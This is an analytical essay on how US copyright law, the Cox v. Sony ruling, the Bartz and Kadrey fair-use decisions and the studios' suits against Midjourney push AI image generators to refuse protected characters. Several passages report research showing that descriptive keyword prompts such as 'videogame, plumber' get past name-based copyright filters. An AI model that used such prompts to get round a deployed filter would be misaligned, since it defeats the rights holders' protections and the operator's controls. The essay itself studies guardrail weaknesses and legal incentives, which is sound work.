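# How Copyright Enforcement Shapes What AI Image and Video Generators Refuse

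## Image and video generators, refusals and the rights at stake

An image or video generator is a program that produces a picture or clip from a written request, called a prompt. OpenAI's GPT Image, Google's Imagen and Midjourney are commercial examples. Stable Diffusion is open, and anybody can download and run it. The commercial services refuse some requests, such as those for a film superhero or a real person undressed, and return an error message instead of a picture.

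A guardrail is any measure in a deployed generator that blocks, alters or prevents an output. A refusal occurs when a guardrail leaves the user with no image or video. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), filters can intercept a prompt before it reaches the model or an output before it reaches the user.

Companies add some guardrails because certain pictures hurt people, most clearly sexual images of children. They add others because film studios, artists and other rights holders (people or companies that own a copyright, a trademark or a right in a likeness) sued them, sent warning letters or signed licences. This section covers the guardrails that arose for these commercial reasons, and whether protecting characters such as Batman helps or hinders efforts to protect people.

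### From prompt to picture

Many generators, including Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. To train one, a developer gathers an enormous collection of captioned pictures. The training program adds random noise to each picture in stages until little but static remains. The model is a neural network, in effect a long mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes the noisy picture and its caption and estimates the noise. The weights start out random, so the first estimates are worthless. After each attempt, the program measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Over millions of pictures, the weights come to encode which shapes and colours go with which words. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* explains that a system must learn from examples what cats and cars look like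 before it can draw a cat driving a car.

Generation runs the process in reverse. One component converts the prompt into numbers, and the program fills a canvas with random noise. The model estimates the noise, the program subtracts some of it, and these two steps repeat, often a few dozen times. Each time, the numbers from the prompt steer the estimate towards pictures that fit the prompt. The same prompt gives different pictures because each run starts with new noise. Video models do much the same with a sequence of frames.

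The model can reproduce only what its weights encode and does not look up stored pictures. The weights may encode something very general, such as what a plumber looks like, or something specific enough for the model to reproduce part of its training data. Researchers call the second case memorisation. The U.S. Copyright Office lists duplicates in the data, repeated training on one example and the number of weights among the factors that affect how often it happens.

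### Snoopy and the plumber

Famous characters are close to a worst case for copyright. If the training data contain thousands of pictures captioned "Snoopy", the poses, backgrounds and drawing styles will vary, so training reinforces none of them in particular. But it reinforces the white dog with black ears every time, because he appears in every picture. The model can then reliably draw new Snoopys, even if it cannot reproduce any one of the original drawings.

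Copyright law protects a character's recognisable features as well as individual drawings of it. The more abstractly the law protects a work, the more likely a generator is to copy it, which the law professor Matthew Sag named the Snoopy problem. The U.S. Copyright Office cites this idea when it notes that memorisation may be more common than studies of near-exact copies suggest, if copying a character's recognisable features also counts.

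An image generator can produce a copyrighted character even when the prompt doesn't name it. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. The prompt doesn't mention a red cap, a moustache or blue overalls. But a picture on the web whose caption mentions both video games and plumbing is very probably a picture of Mario, so when the model steers the static towards pictures that suit those words, it produces his features too. The user may not have wanted Mario in particular. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 blocked prompts that named Mario but still drew him from descriptive keywords.

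To measure the effect, He and colleagues assembled 50 characters from films, animation and games. Their main test model, the open Playground v2.5, drew about 60% of them when the prompt gave the name, and about 48% from a 60-word description without it. They then ranked single keywords by how often each appeared beside the character's name in the captions of LAION, a public collection of web images that many developers have used for training. Prompts with five of these keywords worked almost as well as the full description, and prompts with twenty worked better. Keywords also produced characters in a video model. These results are good evidence for the explanation by captions, as is the finding that slightly misspelt names generally failed. An AI judge with 82.5% accuracy counted the characters.

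Those models are old now, but newer ones still do the same. In March 2026, Hoag, Modas and colleagues tested fourteen generators for *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), using prompts that described characters, celebrities and logos without naming them. On average, 27–28% of those prompts still produced something recognisable. The figure is rough, because the automated detector used to measure it was right on only about two-thirds of a set of labelled test images. Even so, the rate is far too high for a list of forbidden names to be a sufficient safeguard.

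Training a model only on openly licensed images does not reliably keep protected characters out of its results either. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) prompted a version of CommonCanvas, a model trained only on such images, for SpongeBob SquarePants, and it drew him. They interpret this as the model generalising beyond its training data. A simpler explanation is that the data may have included photographs of SpongeBob toys, costumes or murals, since a photographer can license the photograph but not the character in it. Either way, a developer who wants to keep SpongeBob out of the results has to control what the finished system returns.

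### The rights and who answers for them

The rules that follow are those of the United States, where dozens of suits over generative AI are pending.

Copyright gives the owner of an original work exclusive control over copying it, adapting it, distributing it, and performing or displaying it in public. It covers the expression but not the idea, so anyone may draw a cartoon mouse. Copyright in a character extends this control beyond any single drawing. Courts grant it where the character has consistent, identifiable traits and is especially distinctive. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a federal appeals court found that the Batmobile qualified.

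A work can infringe copyright without being an exact copy. The usual test is substantial similarity, which means that the new work takes enough protected expression from the old one for an ordinary viewer to notice. Pictures meet this test much more easily than prose. Sag (2026) points out in *Copyright's Jagged Frontier* that a recognisable sketch can infringe the copyright in a character, while literary works require much closer copying. The U.S. Copyright Office considers outputs showing near-exact film stills or copyrightable characters likely to infringe.

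Fair use is the main defence. It makes some unlicensed uses lawful, and a court decides which by weighing four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the original work;
- how much of the original the user took;
- the effect on the market for the original.

AI developers invoke fair use mainly to defend training, but a user who makes a parody of Batman might invoke it for a single picture. No filter can easily judge whether a picture is fair use, and Sag accepts that filters will block some lawful expression.

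Trademark and likeness rights often come up alongside copyright. A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that identifies a product's source, and owners typically complain that someone else's use of it confuses buyers. A likeness right is a person's right to control commercial or deceptive use of their face or voice. It is separate from copyright because a person's face is not a work of authorship, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* series covers digital replicas in a separate part, published in July 2024. A generated still of Daniel Craig as James Bond, typing on a laptop with an Apple logo, could involve all three rights. Because one filter often covers all three, a count of "copyright" refusals can include many that have nothing to do with copyright.

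Direct liability falls on the party that itself infringes. With a generator, it is arguable whether that is the user, who types the prompt, or the company, whose machine makes the picture. Secondary liability is responsibility for someone else's infringement, and it has two main forms. A company is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it. Contributory liability used to reach anyone who knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed that rule in a case about Cox, an internet provider whose customers shared music files. According to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Court held that Cox was not contributorily liable because it had neither induced the infringement nor provided a service tailored to it. Ochoa (2026)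 notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the decision did not purport to settle vicarious liability.

Under the notice-and-takedown system in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a rights holder notifies a website that is hosting an infringing file. If the site removes the file promptly and meets some further conditions, it owes no damages, and it has no general duty to look for other infringements. The system rests on the assumption that a user uploaded the file. Midjourney has pleaded section 512 in its defence against Warner Bros., but Brooklyn Law School observes that a service that generates the picture itself is hard to equate with YouTube.

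### Two purposes and two claims

A copyright filter is a guardrail meant to stop outputs that resemble protected works. A safety restriction is a guardrail that a company adopts to prevent harm to people, for instance through non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent). The two differ in purpose but may use the same technology. Hoag and colleagues liken guardrails for characters, logos and celebrities to the filters that developers already use for nudity and toxic content. A program that recognises a singer's face could block both an unlicensed advertisement and a sexual fake. A tester may be able to learn from an error code that content moderation stopped a request, but not which rule applied.

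Copyright claimants want control and payment, so any effect their enforcement has on safety is unintended. Warner Bros. has asked the court for up to $150,000 per infringed work and for an order against further use of its material. Disney sued Midjourney in June 2025 but that December announced a licence for OpenAI's video generator Sora to use some of its characters, so its complaint was evidently about permission. Copyright filters tend to become a way to collect payment, as YouTube's Content ID has. It checks uploads against rights holders' files, and by Sag's account it has paid those rights holders more than $12 billion. In over 90% of claims, they left the video up and took a share of the money. A copyright filter can therefore allow material once the owner agrees to terms, whereas no fee would make sexual images of children acceptable. Payment is less likely to settle disputes over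 likeness rights, since an actor may object to a fake for reasons of dignity and not care about the money.

The reuse claim holds that companies develop tools, rules or staff for copyright filtering and later use them against other harms. Sag makes a similar argument, that copyright is producing "zones of contingent permission", a template he expects to recur elsewhere in AI governance. But he is forecasting the form of future rules, and the reuse claim needs cases. A case would support the claim if a company set up a detector, a complaints channel or a review team for rights holders and later used it against another harm, such as non-consensual intimate imagery. It would count against the claim if the safety tool came first, if the two systems shared nothing, or if a copyright tool failed when somebody tried it on another harm.

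*InGuard* (2026), a research guardrail for image models, flags five characters, including Elsa and SpongeBob. Its tests check that it does not flag lookalikes, such as a round blue robot animal that resembles Doraemon. One system can evidently serve both copyright and safety purposes. But the characters are only one category within a safety project, so the example does not show that a tool built for copyright was later used for safety.

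The crowding-out claim is that copyright filtering takes effort or attention that would otherwise go to other harms. This is hard to prove because it depends on what companies would have done without copyright filtering. Evidence for it would include staffing records of a company moving reviewers from abuse reports to studio complaints, or a safety feature delayed because its engineers were building a character filter. The claim would be weaker if safety teams held steady or grew while copyright work expanded, or if the copyright work was paid for from a legal budget that would never have gone to safety. If a generator blocks SpongeBob more reliably than fake nudes, that is only suggestive, since SpongeBob may simply be easier to detect.

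Both claims could be true of different resources. Building a copyright filter can crowd out other safety work by using up engineers' time, but the resulting software can be reused. For example, a company might take three engineers off abuse detection for half a year to build a character detector, then adapt it to find real people's faces in sexual images. Whether people were safer at the end would depend on what happened during those six months and how well the adapted tool worked.

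## Why liability law rewards a developer who blocks outputs

The US Copyright Act does not require a developer to put a filter on an image generator. Developers install copyright filters to limit their liability, which depends on what a rights holder can prove. A rights holder can argue that the developer infringed directly, contributed to a user's infringement, induced it, or is vicariously liable for it. A filter helps the developer against each argument, but much more against some than others, and it can also give the plaintiff some evidence.

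### Direct infringement

According to the U.S. Copyright Office, a plaintiff must prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original elements of the work. The plaintiff does not have to prove that the defendant knew of the infringement or intended it. Ochoa makes this point about websites that host users' files, and it applies equally to a generator, so a company can be liable for a picture of a character its staff have never heard of.

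The company's main defence is that the user made the picture. Many courts require "volitional conduct", an act by the defendant that directly causes the copy. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled on this ground for a cable company whose customers recorded programmes on its remote machines, because the customers had started the recordings. The defence is weaker for a generator, because the cable customer chose a particular programme, whereas someone who types "videogame, plumber" supplies none of Mario's features. The Copyright Office has left the question of who is liable for outputs to a later part of its series.

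The company doesn't need this argument if a filter stops the picture, but it matters where the filter sits. A prompt filter acts before any picture exists, while an output filter discards a picture the company's machine has already made. A determined plaintiff could call that discarded picture an infringing copy. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about the chatbot Claude, did not have to decide whether such copies infringe because, as Wiggin and Dana's *Bartz v. Anthropic* points out, the authors who sued did not challenge the text the model produced before filtering.

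### Contributory infringement after Cox

Before Cox, one appeals court's knowledge test for online services strongly favoured filters. An operator was liable if it knew that specific infringing material was available on its system and could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, but did not take them. Under that rule, a studio's letter listing its characters gave the operator the required knowledge, and filtering the characters' names was an obvious simple measure.

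*Cox v. Sony* tested whether knowing about customers' infringement is enough to make a company liable for it. According to Ochoa, record companies sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices in 2013 and 2014 about customers who were sharing music. Cox had a thirteen-strike policy that began with polite requests. It cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or $1 billion in total. The appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but upheld contributory liability, because Cox had kept known infringers as customers to avoid losing revenue.

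The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

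A general image generator easily passes that last test, since it can draw a cat driving a car. If lower courts apply the opinion literally, a company could ignore a thousand letters about Batman and still not be contributorily liable for what its users make. Cox therefore weakens the incentive to filter that comes from contributory liability. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, complained that internet providers no longer face a realistic prospect of secondary liability whether or not they act against infringement. Midjourney has already relied on Cox in a motion.

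Courts may not extend the ruling that far. Cox carried data between other people's computers, while a generator produces the infringing picture itself, and the ruling has no bearing on a claim of direct infringement. Sotomayor excused Cox because a notice identified only a connection, which might serve a family, a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password or a university residence. A company that runs a generator, however, can see the account, the prompt and the picture. Only two justices adopted this reasoning, but it gives a lower court an obvious way to distinguish the case.

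The majority gave judges little help with services unlike Cox's. Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* notes that the majority's discussion cites no lower-court decision except the one under review. Ochoa reports that one court has already distinguished the Cox decision, on grounds he finds tenuous. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, can imagine AI companies citing the decision when a system does something they never intended.

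Trademark owners may still have an older and stronger rule. Under a 1982 Supreme Court decision, a company is liable if it keeps supplying its product to someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Thomas did not mention that decision, and Ochoa expects defendants to use Cox to attack it. Until they succeed, a warning letter about a logo carries more legal weight than one about a cartoon character. Since many filters cover both, the trademark rule gives a developer a reason to keep a filter it might otherwise drop.

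### Inducement

*Cox* left intact the inducement rule from *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about two companies that distributed file-sharing software. Under that rule, a company is liable if it distributes a product with the object of promoting infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps. In *Grokster*, the Supreme Court relied on three facts. Both companies had courted former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that had lost in court. Neither had tried to develop filtering tools. And both sold advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more.

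The Court added that a missing filter would not have been enough by itself, and Thomas repeated the point in Cox. A developer that fails to filter is therefore fairly safe from an inducement claim unless it also advertises with pictures of famous superheroes, because the missing filter then supports other evidence of what the company wanted. In Cox, Thomas counted the provider's warnings, suspensions and terminations in its favour, although it had cut off very few subscribers for infringement. Even an imperfect filter could probably help a developer in the same way, though it would not cancel out old advertisements.

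### Vicarious liability

Vicarious liability depends on the company's power to supervise and its financial interest. As with direct infringement, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove knowledge. Ochoa expects copyright owners to rely on vicarious liability more now, because the Court did not rule on it in Cox.

Under the supervision requirement, a company's own filters can be evidence against it. In the Napster case, an appeals court held that a service could be liable if it had the ability to police its system and failed to use it. A company that blocks nudity has shown that it can inspect prompts and pictures and stop the ones it doesn't want, so it has trouble explaining why it cannot also block pictures of Batman. A safety restriction may therefore increase a company's exposure to a copyright claim, and the obvious way to reduce that exposure is to add a copyright filter.

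A developer can also avoid vicarious liability by giving up control. Grokster's software worked without Napster's central index, so the company could not stop people from using it to infringe. A developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download likewise cannot supervise what people do with the copies. Vicarious liability therefore encourages filtering mainly by companies that run the generator on their own computers.

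The financial requirement is harder for plaintiffs to meet. In Cox, the appeals court threw out the vicarious liability verdict because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed, and Sony had not shown that the chance to infringe attracted them. The Supreme Court declined to review that part. A company that charges a flat subscription for its generator could make the same defence, but a studio might well find evidence that people subscribe in order to draw its characters. If the company blocks those characters, the studio will find it much harder to argue that they attract customers.

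### Filters as part of the fair use defence

Besides the risk of liability for particular pictures, developers face a potentially larger one over training, because they copied enormous numbers of works to build their models, mostly without permission. Their fair use defence now rests partly on what the finished system shows the public.

The clearest example is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in Bartz. Anthropic had trained the language models behind Claude on books. It had bought and scanned some books and downloaded over seven million pirated copies. Judge Alsup assumed that the models had memorised the authors' books and could have reproduced them almost word for word. But Anthropic had added software that filtered users' prompts and the models' answers, and the authors did not allege that any infringing copy had reached a user.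 Alsup held that the training was fair use and "exceedingly transformative", meaning it served a very different purpose from the books themselves.

The absence of infringing outputs mattered to three of the four fair use factors. The U.S. Copyright Office's official summary of the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, notes it under the purpose of the use, the amount taken and the effect on the market. It did not help Anthropic defend its library of pirated books, which Judge Alsup held was not fair use. Because nobody disputed that the filters worked, he never had to decide how good a filter must be. Ropes & Gray's *From Books to Bots* (2025), a note for AI developers, still advises them to install robust output filtering because the lack of infringing outputs was central to the ruling.

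Two days later, Judge Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued over the training of Llama, Meta's family of language models. Meta said it had trained Llama not to repeat its source texts, so this guardrail was part of the model rather than a separate filter. Legal Newsline quotes Chhabria's finding that Llama would not produce more than 50 words of any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract the text. He therefore rejected the argument that Llama reproduced snippets of their work.

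Chhabria thought plaintiffs would often win with a different argument, that a company has copied works to build a product that floods the market with competing ones. A copyright filter is little use against this argument, because the competing works need not resemble any particular work. A studio can lose business to a new cartoon mouse that infringes nobody's copyright. Alsup had dismissed this kind of harm by comparing it to teaching schoolchildren to write, a comparison Chhabria called inapt. Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued it presented no evidence of such harm, and the ruling affects only them. If other judges follow Chhabria, a filter will remove one argument against fair use but not the stronger one.

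In its 2025 report on AI training, the U.S. Copyright Office reasons that effective restrictions on outputs make a system less able to serve the purpose of the original works, so the training may be more transformative. At the other extreme, it describes a developer who further trains an image model on a popular animated series and then uses it to generate the characters. The Office finds it hard to see that use as transformative unless the new pictures comment on or parody the series.

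Guardrails also affect how the Office treats the copying of whole works, which normally weighs against fair use. The Office draws on the Google Books case, in which Google scanned entire books but showed a searcher at most three snippets of a book per search term, each about an eighth of a page, and permanently withheld one page in ten. Nobody could assemble a substitute for the book, so the court did not count the complete copies against Google. By analogy, the Office would give less weight to a developer's copying if adequate safeguards keep the protected material from the public. The benefit to a developer therefore depends on how well its filter works, and the Office notes that no guardrail is infallible and that litigants disagree about the effectiveness of existing ones.

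Courts do not have to follow the report, which the Office released as a pre-publication version. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025), the report appeared one day after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress and one day before the administration reportedly fired the head of the Copyright Office.

### Getty, and the objection about text models

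In one case that did concern pictures, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, in the English High Court, partly over images the generator had produced. After the case began, Stability blocked the prompts Getty had complained about, and Getty dropped its copyright claim over outputs before closing arguments. Mishcon de Reya comments that Getty had in effect obtained the remedy it wanted, and Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes the claim as redundant once the prompts were blocked.

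Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* gives a slightly different account, linking the end of both the training and the outputs claims to a lack of evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK. That is a good reason to drop a claim about training, but the place of training has no obvious bearing on pictures delivered to British users, so the explanation based on blocked prompts is more convincing. Either way, the High Court no longer had an outputs claim to decide when its *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) appeared on 4 November 2025.

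Stability got rid of part of a major lawsuit by blocking a known set of prompts, about the least expensive kind of filter. Blocking might not end an American plaintiff's claims so easily, because it does not undo the images users have already received, and a studio seeking large damages over those images would have a reason to continue.

None of these cases shows a filter protecting an image generator in court. Bartz and Kadrey concerned text and training, Cox concerned internet connections, and Getty dropped the relevant claim. The rulings by Alsup and Chhabria also do not bind other judges, because they are trial court rulings. A developer that installs a filter to reduce its liability therefore cannot be sure that courts will rule in its favor.

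But the four fair use factors are the same for pictures and text, and a filter matters more for pictures. Alsup's case involved no allegedly infringing outputs, and in Chhabria's the model reproduced at most 50 words. The developer of an unfiltered image model would struggle to show a court anything similar, because such a model drew about 60% of famous characters on request in tests by He and colleagues. Even the fourteen generators that Hoag and colleagues tested in 2026 produced something recognisable for more than a quarter of prompts that avoided names. An image developer can therefore be less sure than Anthropic was that a filter will satisfy a judge.

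### What refusing a character is worth

US courts can award statutory damages without the copyright owner having to prove financial loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, which broadly means the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility. The owner must have registered the work in time.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to refuse one character for a year. Let *B* be the profit it would lose by refusing, *p* the probability that the owner brings a claim if the company doesn't refuse, *s* the probability that the claim succeeds, *A* the award, and *L* the company's legal costs for that claim. Ignoring the cost of the filter itself, refusing pays when:

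*p* × (*s* × *A* + *L*) > *B*

In the simplest case, every claim succeeds and there are no legal fees, so the break-even probability is *B* divided by *A*. The table shows this probability for three invented profit figures.

| Yearly profit from the character | Award of $750 | Award of $30,000 | Award of $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 13% | 0.33% | 0.07% |
| $1,000 | refusing never pays | 3.3% | 0.67% |
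| $10,000 | refusing never pays | 33% | 6.7% |

If the company earns one cent per picture, it must generate 100,000 pictures of the character to make $1,000 in a year. At the maximum award, refusing them all saves money if the probability of a claim exceeds 0.67%, or about 1 in 150. If the company expects to win half of such claims, the threshold doubles to 1.3%. If each claim also costs it $75,000 in legal fees, win or lose, the threshold falls back to 0.67%. For a character owned by a studio that is already suing AI companies, the probability is surely higher than all of these. The author of an obscure, unregistered webcomic cannot get statutory damages, so the company has much less reason to refuse.

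Statutory damages are awarded per work infringed, so a company that draws Batman a million times may owe no more in statutory damages than one that draws him once, although it has earned far more from him. But the owners of the most popular characters are also the most likely to notice and sue, and they can base a claim on several films or comics featuring the same character. This gives developers a reason to block those characters, even though the per-work rule alone would favor allowing them. Owners can also sue over many characters at once. At $150,000 per work, the award for a thousand works would be $150 million. Combining the claims doesn't change the average loss per work, but a small company might not survive paying it all in one judgment.

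Under the per-work rule, if a filter stops nine out of ten pictures of Batman, the tenth can still justify a full award. But fewer pictures in circulation make the owner less likely to find one and sue, and the company can cite its filtering as evidence that it did not infringe wilfully. Suppose the filter reduces the probability of a successful claim from 5% to 2%, and a finding that the infringement was not wilful reduces the maximum award from $150,000 to $30,000. The expected loss at the maximum award then falls from $7,500 to $600. The lower maximum is not guaranteed, because the plaintiff would argue that a filter with Batman's name in it proves the company knew he was protected.

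A company that has promised to cover its customers' copyright liability has a further reason to filter outputs.

Over-refusal costs the company little. It means refusing a lawful and harmless request, such as one for an obvious parody of Batman or a caped hero who resembles no existing character. If the filter wrongly refuses 5,000 such requests in a year, the company loses $50 at one cent each, which raises the break-even probability at the maximum award by only 0.03 percentage points. The user who wanted the parody loses more, but has no claim under copyright law, because fair use is a defence against being sued and does not oblige anyone to supply a picture. The law also gives a generator's users no equivalent of the counter-notice that people can send under section 512 when a hosting site removes their video after a copyright complaint.

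The cost rises sharply if customers leave. If 500 subscribers cancel because of refusals, and each was worth $100 a year in profit, the company loses $50,000, and the break-even probability for a single work rises to 33%. Companies therefore have a reason to loosen a filter when it annoys paying customers who could move to a rival, but much less reason when the refusals mostly affect free users.

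## Filters demanded by plaintiffs, courts and regulators

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. allege that Midjourney weighed those costs and chose not to filter, and they want a federal court in California to stop it from operating without copyright filters. A Chinese court has already ordered one company to block a character, and Anthropic has promised music publishers that it will keep its song lyrics filter running. The European Union and China have also included output controls in their rules for AI developers.

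### What the studios want blocked

According to Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), both studios wrote to Midjourney before suing. Disney wrote about characters including Spider-Man, Buzz Lightyear and R2-D2, and Universal about Shrek, the Minions and others. In December 2024 Midjourney told Disney's lawyers that it was reviewing their letter, but they heard nothing more. Universal got no reply. The studios sued on 11 June 2025.

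Disney and Universal want damages and an injunction, a court order that would bar Midjourney from offering its image service "without appropriate copyright protection measures". They asked for the same order against its video service, which had not yet launched. Their complaint describes two such measures: rejecting prompts that ask for the studios' characters, and screening finished pictures before the user sees them. Warner Bros. Discovery's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 4 September, adds a third, keeping the studio's works out of the training data.

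Disney attached a list matching its registered films to their characters, such as Elsa and Olaf for *Frozen*. The studios' own examples show that blocking characters' names, though easy, would achieve little. Warner Bros. got Superman, Batman and the Flash from the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle". Georgetown Law's *Disney, NBC Universal, and DreamWorks File Major IP Lawsuit* (2025) highlights "animated toys", which produced characters from *Toy Story*. A prompt filter could stop these pictures only by refusing all requests for superhero battles and animated toys, so meeting the studios' demand depends mostly on screening the finished pictures.

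The complaint does not define "appropriate". Federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, so a judge who sided with the studios would have to decide how many depictions of a character like Batman a filter may let through.

An American judge faced this problem in March 2001, when she ordered Napster to block songs once the record companies had supplied the title, the artist and the name of a matching file. Users evaded the block by misspelling the names. By July Napster reported that a new system stopped more than 99% of the listed songs, but the judge told it to stay offline until it stopped all of them. An appeals court later upheld that order, and Napster never reopened the free service.

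No image generator could be confident of meeting that standard. Georgetown Law expects that even the order the studios have requested would force Midjourney to shut down at least temporarily. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, denies wanting to close the company. He says the studios only want it to stop copying their films and programmes (Сизов, 2026, *Midjourney*).

The studios' request for filters could matter even if they lose the argument over training. *These Aren't the Droids You're Looking For*, an analysis by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, points out that a court could find the training to be fair use and still require Midjourney to stop its service from producing infringing pictures.

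### The argument from existing safety filters

To show that Midjourney could block characters, Disney and Universal point to what it already blocks. When a subscriber asks for nudity or violence, the service returns a message that "the AI Moderator is unsure about this prompt". Midjourney's community standards exclude four kinds of content:

- content that disrespects, harms or misleads about public figures or events;
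- hate speech and explicit or real-world violence;
- nudity and overtly sexualised images;
- imagery that people might consider culturally insensitive.

Midjourney states in its terms of service that it blocks some prompts automatically and may ban users who repeatedly infringe copyright. The studios conclude that the company controls its outputs but has chosen not to use that control for their benefit.

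Midjourney can evidently inspect a request and refuse it, but that doesn't mean it can recognise Buzz Lightyear. A nudity detector looks for something that is much the same in every picture, whereas a character detector has to distinguish thousands of separate designs and be updated as studios release new ones. The rule about public figures is closer to what the studios want, because enforcing it requires identifying particular people, at least by name. A list of superheroes' names works in the same way as a list of politicians' names.

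The legal judgement is harder than the technical one. Midjourney can ban nudity as a house rule without asking whether a particular nude is lawful, but whether a picture of Batman infringes copyright depends on who asked for it and what they will do with it. In Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), the lawyer Yelena Ambartsumian says that working out whether an output infringes is "not so simple". The studios propose blocking the character altogether, which avoids the question but would also block lawful parodies.

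The plaintiffs also argue that rival services already screen pictures and refuse prompts. In that passage, they don't name any rivals or give figures for how well the measures work. They claim in one part of the complaint that Midjourney could "easily" stop the infringement, and in another that it could stop or "at least minimize" it. The second claim is easier to defend, given how often prompts without names still worked in the tests by Hoag and colleagues.

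Midjourney launched its video generator on 18 June 2025, a week after Disney and Universal sued. Warner Bros. Discovery alleges that the service at first refused to animate many pictures of Warner Bros. characters, including pictures Midjourney had generated. In August Midjourney announced that improved video moderation would mean "fewer blocked jobs", and Warner Bros. says the refusals then stopped. If that is right, Midjourney ran a copyright filter for roughly two months and removed it while the Disney and Universal suit, which faulted it for lacking one, was pending.

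Warner Bros. goes too far in treating the temporary block as proof that Midjourney knew the pictures infringed, because a company may block a picture simply to avoid a lawsuit. The parts of the announcement quoted in the complaint also don't mention characters or copyright, so Midjourney may just have loosened a system that was refusing too many requests of all kinds. Still, the episode is better evidence of what Midjourney can do than the nudity rules are, because it involved the studio's own characters.

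The law firm Sterne Kessler concludes that Midjourney's moderation "backfired". A developer would gain little by moderating less, however, because the studios also base their claim of control on the fact that Midjourney runs the image generator and chose its training data.

### Midjourney's answer

In its *Defendant's Answer to Complaint*, filed on 6 August 2025, Midjourney calls training "a quintessentially transformative fair use" and cites the rulings for Anthropic and Meta. Those rulings help Midjourney less than the quotation suggests because both judges had almost no copied output to consider, whereas the complaints against Midjourney contain many pages of output showing characters such as Yoda and Superman.

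Midjourney's second argument is that its users are responsible. According to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025), the company says that its terms forbid users to infringe anyone's intellectual property, and that it cannot tell which users are infringing because people can have legitimate reasons to make pictures of popular characters. The studios are a good example, since Midjourney says they are among its users. A Disney employee who asks for Buzz Lightyear infringes nothing, but the kind of filter Disney wants would refuse the request unless Midjourney exempted Disney's account. Randall McCarthy, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, adds that a generated picture may be only a draft that the user goes on to change.

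Midjourney also argues that the studios should have used the notice-and-takedown system, sending Midjourney the web address of each picture they objected to. Such notices could work for Midjourney's Explore page, a public gallery where the studios found rows of pictures by searching for "Yoda" or "Shrek". But they can't help with a picture that a user has downloaded and never displayed, because the studio doesn't know it exists. They also don't prevent new pictures, which Midjourney can generate in about a minute. If the studios have to send notices, they must pay people to search for pictures indefinitely, whereas with a filter most of the cost falls on Midjourney.

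According to Sterne Kessler, Midjourney also argues that any copying was trivial and that the studios have "unclean hands", because they use Midjourney and train generators on copyrighted material themselves. A court can refuse an injunction to a plaintiff who has behaved improperly in the same matter, so the unclean hands defence threatens the studios' request for a filter more than their claim for damages.

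### The case in 2026

The court has since consolidated the Warner Bros. case with the earlier one, before Judge John Kronstadt. The parties spent much of 2026 on discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. Midjourney wanted to know how the studios use AI. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a magistrate judge, who handles such disputes for the trial judge, ordered the studios in June to produce some of this information but rejected broader requests. Сизов explains that the order covers generative AI only where its use results in images and videos for consumers.

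Midjourney asked the court on 29 June to review that limit. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if the studios train models on other people's works, that is "powerful evidence" that the industry considers the practice fair. The argument concerns training, so a studio that trained a model to draft storyboards would not show that selling subscribers pictures of Darth Vader is fair use.

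One of Midjourney's requests does bear on filters. The company wants every prompt the studios typed into its service and every picture they got back, not only those the studios consider infringing. The full record would show how often the studios tried and failed to get such a picture. Getting Buzz Lightyear from a vague prompt such as "animated toys" would suggest a serious problem if it happened on the first attempt, but a much less serious one if it took fifty.

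On 29 September the magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must copy all the image and video data used to train its models into storage that the studios' lawyers control. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), this covers the video model and versions 4 to 8 of the image model, and includes the captions. The studios' experts could use the captions to repeat the keyword analysis by He and colleagues on Midjourney's own data and find which innocent-looking prompts a filter would have to catch.

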